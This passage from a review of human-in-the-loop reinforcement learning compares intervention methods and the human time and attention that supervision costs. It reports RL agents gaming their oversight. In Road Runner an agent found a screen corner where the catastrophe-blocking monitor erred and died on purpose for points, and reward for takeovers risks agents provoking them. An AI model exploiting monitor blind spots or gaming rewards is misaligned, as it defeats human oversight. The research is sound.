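The interventions were essential for some tasks. When Luo, Xu and colleagues replaced them with more demonstrations, 200 in total, the success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Without demonstrations or interventions, the robot failed at all three tasks. Other methods with 200 demonstrations also did worse than HIL-SERL on average. Three reinforcement learning methods averaged between 32% and 57% on these tasks, and Diffusion Policy, an imitation method, averaged 34%.

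HIL-SERL's intervention rate fell to zero during training, while HG-DAgger's did not fall consistently. But HIL-SERL also had a reward for task success, which HG-DAgger lacked. The comparison therefore shows what such a reward can add to corrections, but doesn't test whether a value function learned from interventions alone, as in PVP or RLIF, would do as well.

### Other laboratories find the opposite

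Two other teams compared HG-DAgger with HIL-SERL on their own robots, and HG-DAgger did at least as well on every task under normal conditions. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 test attempts per task, and *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.

| Team | Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Closing a bin | 93% | 93% |
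| Zhao and colleagues | Picking up a spoon | 87% | 47% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pushing a T-shaped block | 53% | 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Hanging up a decorative knot | 53% | 0% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Pushing a T-shaped block | 87% | 17% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Unscrewing a cap | 77% | 2% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Fitting a gear | 38% | 7% |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% |
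| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Routing a cable | 5% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues were surprised that HG-DAgger did better than the reinforcement learning methods in the first ten minutes, with an intervention rate no higher than theirs. They suggest that their larger workspace explains this. Objects could move by up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the robot could rotate freely, so the reinforcement learning methods had more to explore by trial and error.

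However, HG-DAgger was less robust than HIL-SERL. When the researchers moved the bin as the gripper approached its lid, HG-DAgger's success rate fell from 93% to 7%, while HIL-SERL's fell to 33%.

HIL-SERL may also need more time than these comparisons allow. In *Res-HIL*, it eventually reached about the same success rate as the new method on the harder of two peg-insertion tasks, but it took longer and generally had a higher intervention rate. *HiFun* (2026) gave it one hour on six tasks, and it still needed frequent help at the end. In *UniIntervene* (2026), it averaged 81% success over five tasks, with an intervention rate of 34%. All of these papers propose methods that compete with or extend HIL-SERL, so the researchers had more reason to tune their own methods than HIL-SERL.

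The winning methods in both laboratories' comparisons combine values with imitation. Zhao and colleagues' method trains the policy to choose actions with high values, while a cloning term pulls it toward the operator's actions, most strongly where the operator is consistent. On the bin task, performance dropped sharply when they removed the value term. When they removed the cloning term, the robot took about 13 minutes longer to learn the task. Imitation seems to speed up early learning, while values allow the robot to improve further.

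Too much imitation can hold the robot back later. Luo, Wang and colleagues restrict the policy to a range of human-like actions and use the values to choose among them. When they added a constant pull toward one human-like action in the cable task, the success rate after about 70 minutes was 45%, compared with 90% without it, though they trained each version only once.

### Which differences hold up?

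All the driving comparisons with human supervisors come from one research group, and its newest method won each time. In 2022, Li and colleagues reported that HACO beat imitation learning by a large margin, but in the PVP comparisons a year later, the imitation method IWR did better than HACO in both simulators. Researchers may tune a new method more carefully than the older ones they compare it with, and they have also had more practice supervising it.

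Human time also limits how often researchers can repeat an experiment. Peng and colleagues ran each reinforcement learning algorithm five times, but ran the interactive methods fewer times. In their main comparisons, they report a spread for only one interactive method, PVP.

They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which inflates the scores. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 0.70 and each gets 50 test drives, the best of the ten will score about 0.80 on average by luck alone. Every method benefits from this, so it affects the scores more than the ranking, but a method whose performance swings widely during training benefits most.

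The advantage over unaided trial and error is large enough to hold despite these problems. PVP matched the best reinforcement learning result in MetaDrive with one twenty-fifth of the steps and without the task reward. PVP's lead over IWR in driving also looks fairly reliable. PVP had the higher success rate in both MetaDrive studies and in CARLA, although it needed fewer human steps than IWR only in MetaDrive.

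The evidence does not support the claim that value methods generally need less human effort than imitation. PPL used fewer human steps than PVP and drove better after the same amount of training. The ranking of HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL depended on which laboratory ran them.

A method that needs fewer human steps also doesn't necessarily need less watching time. In the keyboard experiment, PVP's supervisors steered for 4,600 fewer steps than HACO's. This saved them less than eight minutes at the controls and no watching time.

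## What happens when people intervene late or correct badly?

PVP gives every correction a value of +1, however clumsy, and RLIF penalises the step just before a takeover, even if the problem began much earlier. In 2026, several teams measured when people take over and how good their corrections are.

### When do people take over?

*Q-OIL* provides the most detailed data. Eight people with experience operating robots remotely supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. They watched the arm on a screen and took over with a 3D mouse while it trained with HIL-SERL's algorithm. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, of which people controlled about 40,000.

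To judge what they saw, the researchers trained a separate reference agent for each task. Its value function V*(s) estimates how close the robot is to success in state s. They first compared the robot's action with the reference agent's best action. The gap was about the same when people took over as at other times, so single bad actions did not explain the takeovers. Recent progress did better:

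progress over k steps = V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

For all eight participants, the value had usually levelled off or dropped before a takeover. According to the study's appendix, they intervened when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had told them to do this, the result partly reflects those instructions.

Two studies with other set-ups support the same conclusion. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let them step in once per recording. Their reasons for stepping in included the robot stalling, getting close to obstacles and going back over explored ground. Novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to free itself. However, only five participants counted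 as experienced.

The other study, Wang and Fitzgerald's *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), uses 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm. It tests how well several trained value functions forecast the time left before a takeover. The best one was based on the assumption that value falls steadily until the person steps in, and its forecasts were off by about 0.9 seconds on average. Shuffling the order of the past values made the forecasts worse, so the trend carried information that the individual values did not. Because the data contain only attempts that somebody corrected, the forecasts cover when a person will step in, not whether they will.

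Even the same person does not always choose the same moment to intervene. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 videos of robots failing at manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have taken over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. On a robot that acts ten times per second, a 3.3-second difference would move RLIF's penalty by 33 steps. Remembering earlier viewings may have made the operators more consistent than they would be in live supervision.

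It is also unclear how the timing of interventions changes as the agent improves. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, report that in their earlier experiment people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent, although one might expect them to trust a better robot and react later.

### What a late takeover costs

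Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how delay affects HG-DAgger. They used a simulated humanoid robot, which is too hard for people to control, so a trained network acted as supervisor. The network took over when the agent's recent errors added up to more than a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later takeover. With datasets of equal size, the agent's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Late takeovers don't show the agent how to avoid trouble, and its test runs ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

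In driving simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that human supervisors sometimes took over late, even though no one had asked them to delay. Some delays happened because the supervisor did not react in time, and others because the supervisor noticed a small mistake and waited to see whether the agent would correct it. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

The LfDI method asks the supervisor to rate how late each takeover was. A 1 means the agent had made a minor mistake, a 2 means it would crash within ten steps, a 3 means it needed help immediately, and a 4 means it was too late. LfDI then learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover must have a higher total cost than one that did not, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to the takeover. The agent clones the supervisor's corrections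 and, in all other states, avoids high-cost actions.

| Driving task | Crashed or left its lane area: HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

EIL's failure on the highway shows how much it depends on supervisors reacting quickly. If the supervisor reacts late, EIL marks many steps of the mistake as good enough because they fall outside its fixed window. LfDI was less sensitive to delay but needed accurate ratings. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' ratings with rough guesses, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. Rating takeovers is also extra work, and the highway experiment had more than 2,200 takeovers.

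### How good are the corrections?

The *Q-OIL* researchers measured corrections by how much they delayed success. Suppose that n(s,a) is the number of steps the robot needs if it takes action a in state s and then acts perfectly, and that a* is the best action. The score is

n(s,a) / n(s,a*)

A perfect action scores 1. The average was 1.91 for actions from ordinary human demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections.

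These scores do not mean that a typical correction took three times as long as necessary, because the formula assumes perfect behaviour from the next step on, so a single poor action usually adds only a few steps. High scores probably come from states close to the goal, where one wasted step can double the remaining time, or from serious errors such as dropping the object. The reference agent may also undervalue good solutions that differ from its own, such as grasping an object from the other side. These problems affect demonstrations too, so comparing the two averages is more informative than looking at either alone.

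A second measure scores a whole takeover by dividing the number of steps by which the robot got closer to success by the length of the takeover. If 30 steps of human control bring the robot from 60 steps away from success to 45, the score is 0.5. In the study, 83% of the takeovers scored below 1, the pace of the reference agent, and 30.1% scored below 0, which means the robot was further from success at the end of the takeover than at the start.

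The human action still had a higher estimated value than the robot's in most corrections, ranging from 51.8% to 69.9% depending on the participant. By this estimate, PVP's labels would rank the two actions in the wrong order in 30% to 48% of cases.

### Can a program imitate the supervisor?

Researchers develop most intervention methods with simulated supervisors, because human time is expensive. RLIF's supervisor, for example, compares the value of the agent's current action with that of its own. The *Q-OIL* team proposed one that looks at progress instead:

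probability of intervening = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

Of the values tried for k and δ, a window of nine steps and a threshold of −0.158 best predicted the human takeovers. Because the threshold is negative, the model predicts a takeover when the robot's estimated value drops quickly. If success is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, a drop from 0.605 to 0.447 means the robot went from 50 steps away from success to 80 within nine steps. A robot that stands still has a progress of 0, which is above the threshold, so the model predicts no takeover. The model therefore fits the drops in the data better than the plateaus.

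The team tested the predictions on human data that it had not used for fitting:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Value of the current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

Precision is the share of predicted interventions that really happened, and recall is the share of real interventions that the model predicted. In 1,000 steps with 84 interventions, the progress model would predict about 290 interventions, of which 51 would be correct, and would miss the other 33 real ones. The model is clearly better than the alternatives, but far from accurate enough to predict when a particular person will step in.

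A model that is wrong about individual moments could still be useful for comparing algorithms. To test this, the team had four people supervise six algorithms on two of the simulated tasks, then ranked the algorithms by final success rate. It repeated the comparison with each simulated supervisor. The progress model produced the same ranking as the people, a rank correlation of 1.

A random ranking of six algorithms would match the human ranking perfectly only one time in 720, so the agreement is unlikely to be pure luck. But it is weak evidence that the model's rankings would match for other algorithms or tasks. Three of the six algorithms were versions of one method: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without cloning, and Q-OIL without its bonus. The human ranking also comes from only four people, so two algorithms with similar success rates could swap places in a repeat, which would lower the correlation to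 0.94. A ranking also ignores how far apart the algorithms are.

The choice of supervisor affects how well a method appears to work. HG-DAgger looked better when the simulated supervisor judged single actions, while HIL-SERL looked better when takeovers came at random.

### Q-OIL: a bonus that stays where it is

The Q-OIL method treats corrections as suggestions about what to try. The robot receives a task reward for success, as in HIL-SERL, plus a small bonus for every step under human control. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what the supervisor did, and the robot learns from the task reward whether those actions lead to success.

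A bonus for human control could teach the robot to cause takeovers, as the plain +1 reward did in PVP's preliminary trial. Q-OIL prevents this with two value networks, or critics. The *task critic* learns from the task reward alone, and the *optimistic critic* adds the bonus:

Q_task(s,a) ← r + γ · Q_task(s′,a′)

Q_opt(s,a) ← r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in the next state. Both updates take the value of the next state from the task critic, which contains no bonuses. Each human step therefore gets its own bonus, which does not carry back to the step before.

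The difference is large with the settings used in most of the experiments, b = 0.025 and γ = 0.99. Suppose there were only one critic and the robot had learned to repeat what the supervisor did in a 30-step takeover. The bonuses along the way would add up to about 0.65, and almost all of that would count toward the value of the mistake that led to the takeover. This is as much as the value of being 43 steps from success. With two critics, none of the bonuses count toward the mistake's value.

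The researchers illustrated the problem with an agent that had to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal in a 20-by-20 grid while a supervisor gave imperfect corrections. With one critic, the bonus spread to all the squares the agent had visited. Their values became too high and no longer guided the agent toward the goal, so it got stuck. With two critics, the values rose toward the goal and the agent reached it. In the simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL with two critics worked about equally well for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while with one critic, performance fell as the bonus grew.

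The bonus also limits how much a poor correction can mislead the robot. In a state 50 steps from success, a bonus of 0.025 offsets about four wasted steps. If a human action wastes more than that, the optimistic critic assigns a higher value to the best alternative it has learned, though a weak cloning term still pulls the policy toward the human action. As takeovers become rarer, steps with a bonus make up a smaller share of the training data, so their influence fades.

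### Results with people and robots

In the trials with four human supervisors, Q-OIL had the highest success rate on both tasks and needed fewer interventions than earlier methods. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other, though they might have learned with more steps. HG-DAgger learned something but succeeded less often than Q-OIL.

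The human trials did not include PVP. The team compared it with Q-OIL only under simulated supervisors, so the results do not show how the two methods would compare under human supervisors.

Q-OIL's advantage also depended on the quality of the corrections. In simulations with supervisors of different skill levels, its lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, whose own success rates were between 42% and 58%. With a perfect supervisor, most methods did well and HG-DAgger was competitive.

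On a physical robot arm, one person supervised three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The team then tried two harder tasks with a two-armed robot. It started from a large pretrained model that turns images and instructions into actions, and trained a smaller network to adjust those actions. The comparison method was the same except that it had no bonus:

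| Task | Measure | Without bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a bag's side pocket | Success rate | 0% | 50% |
| | Takeovers | 36 | 17 |
| | Intervention rate | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Success rate | 30% | 70% |
| | Intervention rate | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bag result comes from 30 test attempts per method, and the difference is too large to be luck in the testing. The coffee result comes from ten attempts per method, and two equally good policies would differ by that much about 18% of the time. Each method also seems to have had only one training run per task, so some of the difference could come from chance in training.

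In the bag task, the number of takeovers fell by 53%, but the intervention rate fell by only 28%. The supervisor interrupted the robot less often but stayed in control for longer each time.

### GAINS: planning for inconsistent timing

Like Q-OIL, GAINS relies on a task reward, but it deals with the timing of interventions instead of the quality of the corrections. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same action can lead to different returns, depending on whether the supervisor steps in afterwards. An ordinary value function stores only the average of those returns, whereas GAINS learns their distribution as 25 values, from the worst outcomes to the best.

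To choose an action, the robot draws several candidates from its policy and compares only the lower part of each one's distribution of returns, such as the worst half. Suppose one action has led to returns of 4, 5, 5 and 6, and another to returns of −1, 3, 10 and 10. The second has the higher average, 5.5 compared with 5, but its worst half averages only 1, compared with 4.5 for the first, so the robot picks the first. This steers it away from actions that sometimes provoke a takeover, even if they often go well.

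In the four simulated tasks, people again chose only when to take over, and trained networks made the corrections. On the box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, which the paper reports as a 44% improvement over RLIF and a 67% improvement over HIL-SERL. RLIF also received the task reward in this comparison. On the two easier tasks, AWAC, an older method that imitates actions with high estimated value, succeeded about as often as GAINS and learned faster than the other baselines. AWAC probably benefited from the reliable corrections.

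GAINS beat the other methods most clearly at arranging boxes and straightening a rope. Those were also the only two tasks where the networks that supplied the corrections had been trained with GAINS. The way those networks act may have suited GAINS better than the other methods. However, GAINS also exceeded 90% success with human corrections on two physical tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, after 35 to 60 minutes of training.

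Tests on the box task suggest that much of the gain had little to do with people being inconsistent. Choosing actions without the focus on bad outcomes lowered the success rate by 13.4%. Removing a change to the loss function that gives the rare success reward of 10 more effect on learning lowered it by 30.7%.

### OHP-RL: treating a correction as a direction

A supervisor who pulls a robot away from danger may have no particular next action in mind. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, therefore use a correction as a preference for the human's action a_h over the agent's rejected action a_n. The robot learns from a success reward, and its policy also minimises

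g(s) · (‖a − a_h‖ − ‖a − a_n‖)

where a is the action that the policy now chooses and g(s) is a weight between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent proposed 0 for a single control, such as steering, and the human chose 0.4. Before weighting, the loss is 0.4 if the agent still chooses 0 and −0.4 if it chooses 0.4. The loss is also −0.4 at 0.6, because the agent has moved further in the same direction. Cloning would penalise 0.6 for missing the target, but the preference loss leaves the choice between 0.4 and 0.6 to the task reward.

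The weight g(s) determines how strongly the preference counts. In states where people intervened, it follows the difference between the estimated values of the human's action and the agent's current one:

target for g(s) = σ(Q(s,a_h) − Q(s,a))

The target for the weight is 0.5 when the human's and the agent's actions are equally good, and lower when the agent's action is better. If values stay between 0 and 1, the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, so a correction always keeps some influence. In states without interventions, training pushes the weight toward 0.

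Mo and colleagues compared methods on three tasks with a physical arm. SiLRI, a method from Zhao and colleagues, combines values with cloning.

| Method | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| Modified PVP | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |

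The version of PVP in this table differs a good deal from the original, so its scores cannot show how the original would have done. It raises the value of only the first step of each takeover, and raises it toward 0.1 instead of 1, to avoid distorting the values that come from the success reward.

The most direct test of poor corrections used the sandbag task. The operators only moved the robot away from danger, not toward the goal. The success rate of SiLRI, which copied corrections, fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. Preferences alone were not enough for OHP-RL, which pressed the bell in only 34% of attempts when the task reward had no effect on the policy.

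SiLRI had earlier outperformed plain imitation in a similar test. Zhao and colleagues asked a skilled and an unskilled operator to train a robot to push a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per successful attempt and the unskilled one 125. Late in training, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time across the two operators. HG-DAgger, the imitation method, averaged 63% after an hour, with a much wider spread. When the task was hanging up a decorative knot, HG-DAgger's success rate during training dropped to 40% as clumsy corrections built up in its data.

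The team also found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed learning, because the robot came to depend on help. The team wrote instructions for operators about when to intervene. This may be an easy way to improve the timing, but it means the results come from people who were following a procedure.

### ICoPro: corrections combined with an imperfect reward

The methods above assume that the task reward is right and the human may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where both may be wrong. Its method, ICoPro, is based on the idea that the reward and the human's corrections are likely to be wrong in different situations, so each can make up for some of the other's errors.

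ICoPro does not need anyone to take over while the agent is acting. It repeats three phases:

1. The agent acts on its own. A person then looks at short recordings and, where an action was poor, marks a better one.
2. The agent trains on all the corrections so far until it reproduces most of them.
3. The agent trains on the imperfect reward with TD learning, which also carries the effect of the corrections to other states. A further loss keeps it from forgetting them.

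The loss for the corrections compares the corrected action a_h with the alternatives:

loss = max over a of [Q(s,a) + m(a)] − Q(s,a_h)

The margin m(a) is 0 for the corrected action and a constant for every other action. Suppose the constant is 0.5, the corrected action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has a value of 1.8. The loss is 1.8 + 0.5 − 2.0 = 0.3, and it reaches 0 when the corrected action's value is 0.5 higher than the best alternative's. The loss depends only on this difference, so it works whether the rewards add up to 2 or 200, unlike PVP's fixed targets.

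To save human effort, ICoPro also labels the states that nobody corrected, using the action preferred by an earlier copy of the value network. In the experiments, people or simulated labellers marked at most 1% of the steps.

In the Atari game *Boxing*, ICoPro scored 61.5 with the larger set of corrections, close to the simulated labeller's 66.1. An agent that learned only from the reward scored 2.0, and one that learned only from the corrections scored 25.0. A version of PVP scored 7.8, or 13.4 with the reward added, but the setting was unusual for PVP because the corrections were few and the agent never carried them out. ICoPro also performed well when less than a quarter of the corrections were random actions.

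Jiang, Feng and colleagues then used fewer than 500 corrections from people. In *Seaquest*, where the reward didn't encourage rescuing divers, the agent rescued 3.2 divers per game, compared with 1.9 for the simulated labeller. In a highway simulation where the reward only penalised crashes, the agent learned to overtake at high speed. It crashed in 22% of its test drives, compared with 41% for a policy cloned from the same corrections.

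Working from recordings removes the problem of slow reactions, because the person can study a mistake after it happens. It also means nobody is there to prevent a crash during training, which is acceptable in a video game but not on a road.

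## How much human time does constant watching take?

If an agent must never cause a certain kind of accident, even in its first hour of training, somebody has to watch every step and stop dangerous actions before they happen, rather than correct recordings afterwards. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of supervision in three Atari games and estimated how much of a person's time it would take in harder games.

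### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Their scheme, HIRL (Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning), has three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it and sends a safe action to the game instead. The agent receives a penalty for the proposal.
2. The game pauses while a neural network, the *Blocker*, learns from the log which actions the person would block.
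3. The Blocker replaces the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed, and it goes on checking every action for as long as the agent runs.

The agent learns from the game's score as well as from the penalties. A catastrophe is any action the person considers unacceptable even at the start of training. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the team chose some. In *Pong*, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in *Road Runner*, it must not lose a life on the first level. A person can prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in *Pong* would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

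A missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, so the team set the Blocker's threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe if possible. When the Blocker blocked an action in *Pong*, it always moved the paddle up instead. In *Space Invaders*, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In *Road Runner*, the agent had to choose again. The Blocker always allowed the action it rated safest, so that the agent had at least one move left.

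Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

The *Pong* Blocker also worked for agents it hadn't been trained with. It even stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that had previously been rewarded for doing so. The person therefore doesn't have to repeat the session for each new agent, at least when the catastrophe is this simple.

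### The corner that fooled the Blocker

In *Road Runner*, a coyote chases the player's bird. Agents learn to die on purpose at the right moment because they then repeat part of the first level, where they can earn more points than on the unfamiliar second level.

An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The bird looks different in that position, which presumably misled the Blocker, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent's random exploration had turned up mistakes by the Blocker, and the extra points reinforced the behavior that exploited them. A Blocker can therefore do well on the person's log and still fail later, when the agent behaves differently.

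The team then checked the 20,000 frames of training data and found errors in the labels. Twenty minutes of corrections, followed by retraining, reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. That was a very productive use of human time, but the lower rate would still mean 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

### Why penalties alone did not end the catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that nobody blocked after the first stage, but that still received a penalty for each catastrophe. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could get in a whole game, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

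To find out why, the team took a *Pong* agent that had mastered the game under the Blocker and counted how often it still attempted a catastrophe. They switched off its learning, the randomness in its choice of actions, or both:

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

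When the randomness was removed, the rate rose while the agent was still learning and fell only when learning stopped. This suggests that the main cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it trains on new examples, rather than randomness. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it no longer receives penalties for entering it, and training on other situations gradually changes the network until the agent tries the zone again. Even after an agent had mastered *Pong*, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

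Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found the same cycle even in toy problems. They trained a second network to predict whether a catastrophe was imminent and penalised the agent according to the prediction. This warns the agent before each catastrophe, but unlike a Blocker, the second network can't stop it from acting.

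Later intervention methods may forget less. The *Pong* agent learned with A3C, which trains on recent experience and has no replay buffer, whereas PVP keeps training on old corrections. The *Space Invaders* agent had a replay buffer, and penalties alone didn't stop its catastrophes either. But its algorithm limited every penalty to −1, which may have been too small.

### The cost of a useful label

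The time C that a person spends watching is the time needed per observation, t_human, multiplied by the number of observations, N_all:

C = t_human × N_all

The Blocker needs a certain number of examples of catastrophes, N_cat, and the person has to sit through all the safe observations in between. If ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

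In *Pong*, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, and the log contained 120 catastrophes:

C = 0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s ≈ 4.4 hours

The session was this short because the agent was still making many mistakes. After about 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. By then the person had long since stopped watching. Suppose that the team had started with an agent that was already this careful:

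C = 0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 111 days

| Agent | Watching time per catastrophe | Watching time for 120 catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (ρ = 166) | 2 min 13 s | 4.4 hours |
| Careful agent (ρ = 100,000) | 22 h 13 min | 111 days |

The 111 days include no breaks, so a person working eight hours a day would need 333 working days. Saunders and colleagues put the human limit at 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed a supervisor would have to watch day and night for two weeks.

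The safer the agent is, the more human time each useful label takes. A careful agent may still need a Blocker, because nobody can be sure that its caution will carry over to a new environment, and it may forget what it has learned.

Labels also take longer to collect when the agent seldom reaches the dangerous places. In *Space Invaders*, the agent responded to being blocked by staying left of the leftmost barrier. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have had to watch for 70 hours to collect enough examples at the other two barriers. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a character can fall off ledges in many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all, and they estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

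These extrapolations hold the number of examples fixed, but more varied catastrophes require more examples. The log had enough examples for learning the simple rule in *Pong* but not the many ways of dying in *Road Runner*.

### Does faster learning lower the bill?

Later methods reduce different parts of this human time. In MetaDrive, the supervisor watches at normal speed, so each step takes 0.1 seconds instead of 0.8. Some accidents still happen because nobody approves each action in advance.

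PVP and PPL spread each correction to other states, so the agent needs fewer corrections. EIL also learns from the steps between takeovers, which makes the supervisor's time watching those steps useful too. Other methods reduce the watching itself by calling the supervisor only when needed or by letting software make the correction. But most methods still rely on the operator to monitor the agent, decide when to intervene and make the corrections, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out. Experiments in the earlier *UniIntervene* suggest that the main problem on real robots is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure.

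When a person watches throughout training, a method that learns in fewer steps saves human time. Watching TD3's million steps in MetaDrive would take 28 hours, compared with 67 minutes for PVP's 40,000. PVP4Real's 2,000 steps on a physical robot took about seven minutes.

Faster learning doesn't reduce the time it takes to find the remaining mistakes. Saunders and colleagues recommend more efficient agents because the person wouldn't have to wait as long for them to encounter every danger. But they also warn that such agents can increase the human time required, because they soon stop making the mistakes that the Blocker needs as training examples.

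*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) notes that interventions usually become rarer as the agent improves. The driving experiments show the same trend. If the supervisors in PVP's short and long gamepad runs behaved alike, they watched about two steps for each step they controlled in the first 10,000 steps, and about twelve in the remaining 30,000, which is about six times as much watching for each step of human control.

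The total human time can grow even as takeovers become rarer. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo and colleagues distinguish the effort of taking control from that of teaching and checking the system. A robot that seldom needs a takeover may still need people to label outcomes, audit its behaviour and approve changes.

### How long can a person pay attention?

The formula counts every hour of watching equally, but people become less alert over time. In 1943, the British Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). *Underload on the Road* puts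 most of the decline in the first 15 minutes.

Supervising an automated car has a similar effect. For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to watch for hazards during 40 minutes of simulated automated driving. By the end, participants detected 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). They also reacted more slowly and found the task demanding and stressful.

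Watching can also make people sleepier than driving does. Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, had 59 people complete two simulated drives of about 48 minutes each, one at the wheel and one as supervisor. In the first of three experiments, participants averaged 14.5 slow rolling eye movements, a sign of falling asleep, while supervising and 5.0 while driving. The other two experiments found the same pattern. In a reaction test afterwards, people had more than twice as many lapses after supervising without music as after driving. With music, the number of lapses did not clearly differ, but supervising still made people sleepier.

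People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites visual search experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% or more solely because targets were rare. People can still tell a target from other objects, but they become less willing to report one. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

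Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare events. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the images. They attribute most of the additional misses in the 10% group to mind wandering. Catastrophes in *Pong* were rarer still, falling from 0.6% of observations at first to about 0.001% once the agent had learned to avoid them. As the agent improves, the supervisor's job therefore becomes both longer and harder.

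This research doesn't transfer perfectly to training an agent. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss Hancock's criticism that the decline in vigilance is a product of artificial laboratory tasks, though they point to similar declines in realistic driving and surveillance. People also differ widely, and some studies find no decline. A supervisor has plenty to do early in training, so the vigilance studies are more relevant later, when the agent rarely needs help.

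### What lapses do to the training data

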